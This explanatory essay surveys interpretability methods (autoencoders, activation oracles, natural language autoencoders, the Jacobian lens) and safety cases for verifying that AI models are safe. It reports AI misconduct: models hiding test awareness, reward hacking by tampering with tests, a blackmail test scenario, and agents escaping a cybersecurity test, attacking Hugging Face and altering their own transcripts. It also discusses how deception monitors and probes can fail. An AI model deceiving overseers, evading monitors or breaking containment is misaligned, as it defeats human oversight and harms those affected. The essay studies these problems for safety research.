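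Researchers can also test an interpreter on a problem whose answer they already know. Korznikov and colleagues generated each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all captured about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, but one of the others recovered only 3 of 3,200.

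Parameter decomposition has done better on small problems. Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors. It could still fail on a language model, which is far more complex than these networks.

Goodfire compared its transcoder with a partly understood mechanism in GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number larger than 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt. The transcoder also had units that responded to large numbers, but the most influential one for the answer "18" could favour 62 even when the prompt said 1790. Goodfire suggests that measuring units one at a time may hide what they do together. If so, an auditor would have to understand combinations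 of units, and the explanation would be more complex than it appears from the individual units.

### Virtues besides brevity

The word "simple" can mean several things. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes the number of things an explanation assumes, its length in bits and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. For example, the table of outputs for ten-input parity is a single object and is 1,024 bits long, but one line of code can generate it.

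The same paper lists other qualities of a good explanation. It should predict observations that nobody used to construct it, connect findings that seemed unrelated and make claims that an experiment could refute. It should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit increases

log₂ P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability the explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity in bits. Suppose someone defends a proposed circuit by adding an exception for inputs that do not fit. If the exception takes 30 bits to state and makes the data 2⁵ times as likely, it lowers the score by 25. If it makes the data 2⁵⁰ times as likely, the explanation was incomplete without it.

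Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps, not only its outputs. But researchers need a map from the explanation's steps to the network's activations to compare them, and a flexible enough map can make almost any steps match. A match is therefore convincing only if the map has passed separate tests.

These virtues matter when a safety claim depends directly on an interpreter, as in "the model's deception feature is inactive". A formal proof that a small checker has confirmed does not need them. For claims that depend on an interpreter, the ability to predict new observations is especially useful because an auditor can test it without trusting the dictionary or the map. The auditor can choose new inputs, ask the researchers to predict how the model will respond, and then run the model to check the predictions.

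## When the interpreter is itself a language model

Labelling Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million known features by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person about 1,250 working years. Bushnaq and colleagues automated the labelling even for their four-layer model. Dictionaries and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Someone or something has to interpret their output, and at this scale it is usually another language model.

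### Labels and their scores

The standard way to label a dictionary unit or neuron has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a large collection of text and record where the unit is active.
2. Show a language model the passages that activate the unit most strongly, and ask it for a short label, such as "diseases".
3. Give a second model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict the unit's activation on each token.
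4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is usually their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for guesses.

OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 for both roles to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Few of those labels predicted the activations well. Many researchers now use tests that take less compute, in which the second model only has to identify which passages activate the unit.

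A label can score highly and still miss some activations. Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the activations predicted from its label are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the label misses the activation on the last token completely. The score would be just as high if that weaker activation were the one that mattered for safety.

The tests that take less compute can give high scores to labels that are too broad. Suppose a unit responds to one rare disease, which appears in 1 of every 10,000 passages, and the label is "medicine", which fits 1 in 100. In a test with 50 passages that activate the unit and 50 random ones, the label would be right for about 99.5% of passages, because the random ones are rarely about medicine. In ordinary text, only 1 in 100 of the passages that fit the label would activate the unit. Medical passages about other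 diseases would expose the problem, but only if someone thinks to include them in the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that labels can also fail when the data change.

These scores also don't measure how a unit affects the model's output. Two units might both be active on questions about medicine, while one makes the model more cautious and the other makes it recommend a particular brand. They would get the same label and the same score. To tell them apart, researchers have to change each unit's activation and see how the output changes.

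### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, usually the one it was copied from. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three open models and for Claude Haiku 3.5. The user writes a question such as "Is this positive sentiment?" after a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activations h become

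h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the vector from the target model. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so vectors from different layers arrive at the same strength.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it was given. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

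An oracle could do well on such tasks by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen's team therefore also tested facts that never appeared in the prompt in readable form. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In another, it followed an instruction written in a code. In a third, it had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a name.

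| Hidden fact | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Coded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Invented person's details, open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained oracle |

On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy for the invented people was 35%. These are real improvements, since the oracles had never seen activations from the retrained models. But an auditor who asked for the secret word would still get the wrong answer about four times out of five. Some of the errors may come from the target models rather than the oracles, because the open models may not have stored the facts robustly. They gave the right details more than 80% of the time when asked directly, but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about them.

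Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and report that the oracles often answer even when confidence is low. They give no general rate of invented answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Such inventions are harder to spot when an oracle is given a question, because the question indicates what a plausible answer would look like.

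### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked anything specific. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser V turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor R tries to recover h from those paragraphs alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Both parts of the interpreter start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation h came from. If h comes from two-thirds of the way through the target model, the interpreter has about one and two-thirds times as many layers as the target.

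Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. In some early runs without this step, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation. The reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries alone, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

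This objective doesn't require a description to be true. The verbaliser could encode information for the reconstructor in odd word choices, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information was in the meaning of the words.

But the descriptions contained false claims about the input at what the researchers call "a substantial rate", and further training did not reduce that rate. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. For example, an NLA describing a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use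 for checking individual claims.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims in the output of NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA's descriptions placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while an NLA penalised for false claims throughout training mentioned only a "likely university setting". The一penalised NLA made fewer errors partly because its descriptions were less specific. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase of training worked better, improving accuracy with a much smaller increase in vagueness.

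They also built tests in which the answer was known:

- *Hidden knowledge.* Qwen had to guess the age or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had but did not use when asked.
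- *Misleading hints.* Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option 30 times and then a wrong one. The NLA's description had to reveal whether a wrong answer was due to the hint, which the researchers determined by removing it. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of the training.
- *Fabrication.* Qwen received 62 office tasks that it could not complete, and in some it made up the missing information. The NLA's description had to show that the model represented the information as made up. In transcripts without fabrication, false alarms occurred about 1% of the time.

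Longer training sometimes made an NLA less useful. Its ability to reveal how Qwen solved mathematics problems rose early and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser replaces information an auditor needs with information that helps the reconstructor more. An NLA's reconstruction score is therefore a poor measure of its value to an auditor.

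The result on hints may point to a more basic limit, because whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen and others, in which NLAs and several other methods based on activations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Safety claims are largely about what a model would do in other circumstances. If activations contain little information about that, a better interpreter could not extract it.

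### What a model can put into words

Another limit is that some of a model's processing may not be available in words at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, studied this in several Claude models with a much simpler interpreter, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h affects the final layer at the same and later tokens. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J. The lens then reads off

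softmax(U · norm(Jh)),

where U is the model's own unembedding matrix and norm is its normalisation step. The result is a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later.

The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time across 50 two-step questions.

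These word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, with about 25 active at a time, but they strongly influence what the model reports. The researchers split the representation of each concept into a part made of word directions, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping in the word-direction part of another concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping in the remainder did so in only 5%.

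Other abilities do not depend on the word directions. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in that language. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with "French" changed its answer to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

In a similar experiment, the model had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

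So a model can use information that the lens does not show until a question requires it. The skills in these experiments were harmless, but a dangerous habit could work the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility for hidden triggers, which a model may be unable to describe even when other methods can detect them. The lens also has directions only for single-token concepts, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. An NLA's descriptions recover much more of the variance than the word directions contain, but nobody has shown that they capture the processing the lens misses.

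### An unverified model explaining another

The regress argument describes how these tools are used in practice. Fraser-Taliente's team used an NLA to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of Opus 4.6 and learned its style from Opus 4.5. Another model then judged whether each description showed such a suspicion. Finally, two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

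Even 97% might not be enough, because the team counted a transcript as suspicious if the judge flagged any of its 50 descriptions. If the judge raised a false alarm on 3% of innocent descriptions, independently each time, it would flag 78% of innocent transcripts. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing tests. False alarms must therefore have been much rarer than 3% there, but the team needed the comparison with real use to show this.

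The most obvious reply to the regress is to test the interpreter on questions with known answers, since grading its answers doesn't require trusting it. The results still depend on which cases are sampled. If an oracle recovered all of 300 implanted secrets, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%, but only for secrets like those. Researchers implant secrets by brief retraining, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that such narrow changes are simpler than what happens in real training. A goal that a model developed over months might be stored differently.

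The most important question here, whether a model believes it is being tested, also has no known answer to check against, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente's team instead changed conditions that should affect the belief. They compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic and pushed the activations towards or away from a "this is a test" direction. The NLA's measurements mostly changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a state representing only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. The experiments show that the NLA detects something related to testing, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

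Agreement between interpreters helps if they make different mistakes. If two methods each miss 10% of dangerous features independently, only 1% escape both, but if they miss the same features, the second method adds nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLAs and sparse autoencoders. But both learn to reconstruct the same kind of activations, so both may miss what is rare. NLAs may also disagree with each other. Versions that differed only in their random starting point varied so much on the fabrication test that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare recipes. Researchers can also compare interpreters only on examples, however independent the interpreters are.

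Interventions provide stronger evidence because the target model itself produces the result. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and the edit might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse".

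A second experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt hinted at a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit mentioned no particular answer. The description must therefore have captured something that influenced the choice. But the model's behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. An intervention can also succeed through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, as the parasite features did. And each intervention provides evidence only about the prompts on which it was tested.

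Researchers can also replace the large interpreter with a smaller one. The Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer, J, calculated from the target model by a fixed formula. It cannot produce an invented story like the one about Loyola Chicago, and anyone with the weights and the 1,000 prompts can recompute it. J is an average over those prompts, so the effect on a new prompt may differ. But once J is fixed, the reading is simple arithmetic, so a verifier could in principle bound it over a whole region of inputs, which none of the other replies offers. The bound would apply to the number that the lens returns, not to the claim that this number measures deception. The lens also misses more than a larger interpreter does.

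An interpreter that only suggests where to look hardly needs to be trusted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to NLA descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before anything in the text suggested this. This led researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. Those examples exist whether or not the NLA described the model's state correctly. An oracle's answer could likewise supply the hypothesis for a machine-checked proof.

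No such check exists when an interpreter finds nothing. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens, and researchers usually have to choose a few positions. If a suspicion shows up at 20 of 5,000 tokens, 50 random positions would miss it 82% of the time. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The NLA detected awareness of the test less often than the model stated it openly, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement did not mention that awareness.

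## From an explained mechanism to a claim that a system is safe

Gross and colleagues could write the full specification of their network in one line. For all whole numbers a, b, c and d from 0 to 63,

M(a, b, c, d) = max(a, b, c, d),

where M is the network's output. Nobody has written a comparable line for "the model does not deceive its users". Even a perfect account of a language model's mechanisms would therefore leave open what to prove about them.

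### Writing down "does not deceive"

Suppose we define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. For every input x and statement p, we could then require:

if M asserts p on input x, then B(h(x)) does not contain "p is false".

Here h(x) stands for the model's activations, and B is a function that turns activations into a list of beliefs. To use the formula, somebody has to supply B and show that it is right on every input. If B is a probe, a proof of the formula shows only that the probe's readings never contradict the model's statements. We would also have to define assertion, because a model that writes a villain's lines in a play is not lying to the reader. A model can also mislead people with true statements by leaving out an important fact.

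*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens when someone follows it, so the specification needs a detailed model of the outside world. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* is harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. In borderline cases, people also disagree about whether someone has been harmed.

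A measurable substitute, such as the number of user complaints, is easier to specify. But a substitute that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system is optimised to score well on it (Goodhart's law). A model trained to avoid complaints might learn to give bad advice that users never trace back to it. Similarly, training a model so that a deception probe doesn't activate might make the model honest, or might shift the deception into representations the probe doesn't detect.

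In the discussion of his May 2025 post, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda says that a model unable to imitate a deceptive person is probably impossible to build and not desirable. He instead wants monitoring to detect whether a model is *knowingly* taking high-stakes actions against what people want. This excludes a model voicing a villain in a play, but nobody can yet define "knowingly" in terms of weights and activations.

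### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

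The world model lets a verifier check the effects of a system's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Without one, a verifier might prove that a robot's controller never commands a speed above two metres per second. Proving that the robot never hits anyone also requires a model of how quickly the robot brakes and how people move. Nobody can predict exactly how people will move, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model allow for a set of possible behaviours. The proof must then hold for every behaviour in the set, but it doesn't cover a person who does something outside it.

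"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks options for the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can read to models that experts have fully audited or verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a formula that encodes everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee requires at least a known limit on how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

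Interpretability could help with the verifier by turning parts of a network into ordinary code, as Michaud and colleagues did with small networks, but the proposal does not depend on it. One of its examples is an AI system that translates programs from one language into another. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. If a verifier can prove this for a translation, no one needs to explain or interpret the network that wrote it, but the specification must be complete.

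### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This gives 99% with an ε of one in a million and 10,000 steps, but only 37% with an ε of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps. The guarantee is useful only if someone can justify a very small ε. That may be possible for a braking system, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for an economy.

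They also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. However, such a model might exist only in the weights of another network that nobody can read. A guarantee also has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan.

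Their most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can challenge a written assumption about braking distances more easily than one hidden in the choice of test cases.

Another obstacle is that proving even fairly simple properties of ordinary software takes a lot of specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and hope AI systems will automate the work. In the meantime, they suggest easier targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee limits what any AI system, even a deceptive one, can do with the machine. But it can fail if the proof leaves something out. For example, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

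### Claims of presence and claims of absence

A careful intervention can provide strong evidence for a claim of presence, which is a claim that a particular mechanism exists and affects what the model does on certain inputs. A claim of absence, that no mechanism of a certain kind exists, has to hold for every part of the model and every permitted input.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended, for example by tampering with the tests that grade a program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and the company has built probes that detect the signal as the model works. When a probe raises an alarm, an investigator can read the transcript and look for cheating. If there is no alarm, the model may still be cheating in a way that does not produce the signal.

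When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate probe can also raise mostly false alarms. A commenter on Nanda's post mentioned a deception probe that was 95–99% accurate. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe classifies both honest and deceptive answers correctly 99% of the time. In a million answers, it catches 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flags 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. Nanda says he would be shocked if probes could provide more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models.

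To show that a model never behaves harmfully, we have to account for the part of its computation we can't explain. Suppose a model takes a harmful action whenever a certain score is above zero, and the score is e(x) + r(x), where e is the part we can explain and r is the remainder. If we prove that e(x) never exceeds −4, the model never takes the action as long as r(x) never exceeds 4. An average r of 0.01 doesn't establish this, because r could still reach 10 on a single trigger phrase. We need a bound on r that holds for every input, and such bounds were already loose for a network with 8,320 weights.

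One reader of Nanda's post suggests that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this problem by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might hide. They would not have to bound r, because the system would no longer contain it. But another reader replies that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models it tries to explain. The stripped-down version of Bushnaq and colleagues' small model also predicted text much worse than the original.

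The explained part could also be unsafe. According to another reply in the discussion, information may be hidden in the exact values of activations, and pieces that make sense individually may have unexpected effects together. Nanda's example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks illustrates the same problem.

Another reader thinks a much weaker claim would be enough. In his view, models that are close to aligned will either hide their remaining bad aims or help researchers make the next generation more aligned. We would then need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, not whether it is absent. This is easier to measure, but the measured level could also fall because a model was getting better at hiding deception.

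### What an audit with a known answer can show

In an auditing game, researchers deliberately give a model a flaw, and investigators have to find it without being told what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated version to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. AI agents equipped with NLAs had to investigate a misaligned model from start to finish. They did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

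A flaw planted on purpose lets researchers measure how often an audit succeeds, and this makes a clean result informative. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and the audit finds 90% of such objectives without false alarms. After a clean audit, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the audit would find half of the hidden objectives that arise in ordinary training, the probability that the model has one falls only to about 5.3%. A developer choosing between two models could use either result, although neither proves that the model has no hidden objective. The calculation depends on the audit's success rate for natural flaws, but an auditing game measures its success rate for planted ones.

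### Evidence from inside released models

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and these cards increasingly include evidence from a model's activations. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to find out whether the model recognised tests without saying so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the NLA measured test recognition above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model almost never mentioned that it was being tested.

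If those readings are right, good behaviour in the ten evaluations is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in real use. But low readings in the other six do not show that the model mistook the tests for real use, because an NLA can miss the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their audit findings as case studies supported by other methods, which is a much more limited claim than certifying that the model is safe.

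Good test results also do not settle how dangerous a model is. thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, which discusses the system card for Anthropic's April 2026 model of that name, describes the model as highly aligned by the standards of language models but warns that a model can look aligned without being aligned. Anthropic said that a model can be its most aligned so far and still be the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous. A more capable model is likely to get more important work and less supervision, so its failures can do more damage even if they are rarer.

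Evidence from activations has become more important because models reveal less in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team now works on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on explaining why incidents happened.

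OpenAI uses simpler tools to monitor activations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the activations at every token the model generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

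The second stage is necessary because there are so many tokens. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless token in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms in a billion harmless tokens. An alarm can stop a run before it does damage, but a run that raises no alarms may still be unsafe.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for signs that anyone had examined the agents' activations. He did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51.

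METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that they had made small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not rule out having missed more skilful changes. METR also could not run the main model involved, so it could not test explanations of the model's behaviour on new prompts.

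A word search cannot prove that nobody looked inside the model. The incident also supports using simpler safeguards. As Henry notes, OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case can combine proofs, test results and restrictions on how people may use the system, so it does not require full verification, but it must still show why the evidence supports the conclusion.

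*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments that advanced AI is safe into four categories. One is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, and another is that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. A developer could make either argument without knowing the model's aims. To argue that a model could cause a catastrophe but would not try to, the developer needs evidence about those aims, and the model's outward behaviour can be misleading if it recognises when it is being tested.

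Anthropic explored this problem in sketches of safety cases in 2024. In its scenario, developers cannot rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in tests, or undermine monitoring. They may have circumstantial evidence that the model is not strategically deceptive, but no simple argument to establish it.

OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment. OpenAI recommends checking training data, tracking how often models recognise tests, keeping transcripts that nobody can alter and automatically pausing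 training runs when monitors detect serious problems.

thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, presumably because a list covers only the dangers its authors thought of. OpenAI had an example of this in July. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reported that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests did not capture.

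By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during the research phase it relies heavily on isolating models and giving them no live internet access. "No data leaves the cluster" is much easier to specify than "the model has no harmful aims", and proving it would not require reading the model's beliefs.

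But somebody still has to make sure the isolation works. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. The company now has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. These tests can reveal gaps but cannot prove that none remain.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If other developers accepted such limits, they would have to improve monitoring before building more powerful models, but they would first have to agree on how to measure that improvement.

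### How much weight interpretability should carry

In a 2025 post, Nanda criticises a view he once held. On that view, a deceptive AI system can fake its behaviour but not its thoughts, so interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, or even the only one. He agrees that outward behaviour is weak evidence but thinks this argument ignores equally serious problems with interpretability. He lists errors in the methods, the lack of a known right answer to compare results with, and the difficulty of proving that deception is absent.

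Neel Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach can achieve this for systems far smarter than people. The second-hand account *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he expects neither interpretability nor anything else to guarantee that a model is not deceptive. He still wants to keep investing in interpretability. It can catch some problems that other methods miss, and it can improve those methods, for example by making a model less aware that it is being tested.

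Nanda's 2025 view that chain-of-thought monitoring was an easier way to make progress than interpretability may need revising. He expected models to need written reasoning for tasks at the limit of their abilities, which would make important steps hard to hide. One reader replied that the most worrying future systems would probably reason in ways people cannot observe. The changes in Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra support this concern, although a less informative chain of thought can still expose many problems.

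Because of similar doubts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the chain of thought, and developing something more complicated only if those fail. One reason, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, is that by 2025 attempts to use maps of a model's features for practical tasks such as lie detection had generally done no better than simpler methods. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

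*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older essay, went further and argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. This is too strong when a model contains information that its outputs don't reveal. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but examining their activations might.

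The pragmatic approach has critics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a measurable task, the work that survives is whatever improves the score, even if nobody understands the model any better. Its example is NLAs, because people cannot trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement adds that the uses of major breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict, and that Newton, for example, could not have justified studying mechanics by listing its later applications.

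Amodei gives practical reasons for wanting more than this. He hopes that looking inside a model could help block all jailbreaks and reveal what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also argues that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot fully limit its behaviour. A probe that catches most problems would not be enough for such uses if a few mistakes could do serious harm.

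Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it shifted towards work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is the growing need to monitor and investigate current models, so the shift does not show that full understanding is impossible.

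Nanda also thinks a breakthrough is possible. He does not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research could achieve, and he thinks they may arrive before AI systems far smarter than people. They might, for example, inspect every unit in a dictionary, which would take people far too long. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect AI to do much of the work of writing proofs. A small program could check those proofs, but nobody has a comparable way to check a label such as "no deception found".
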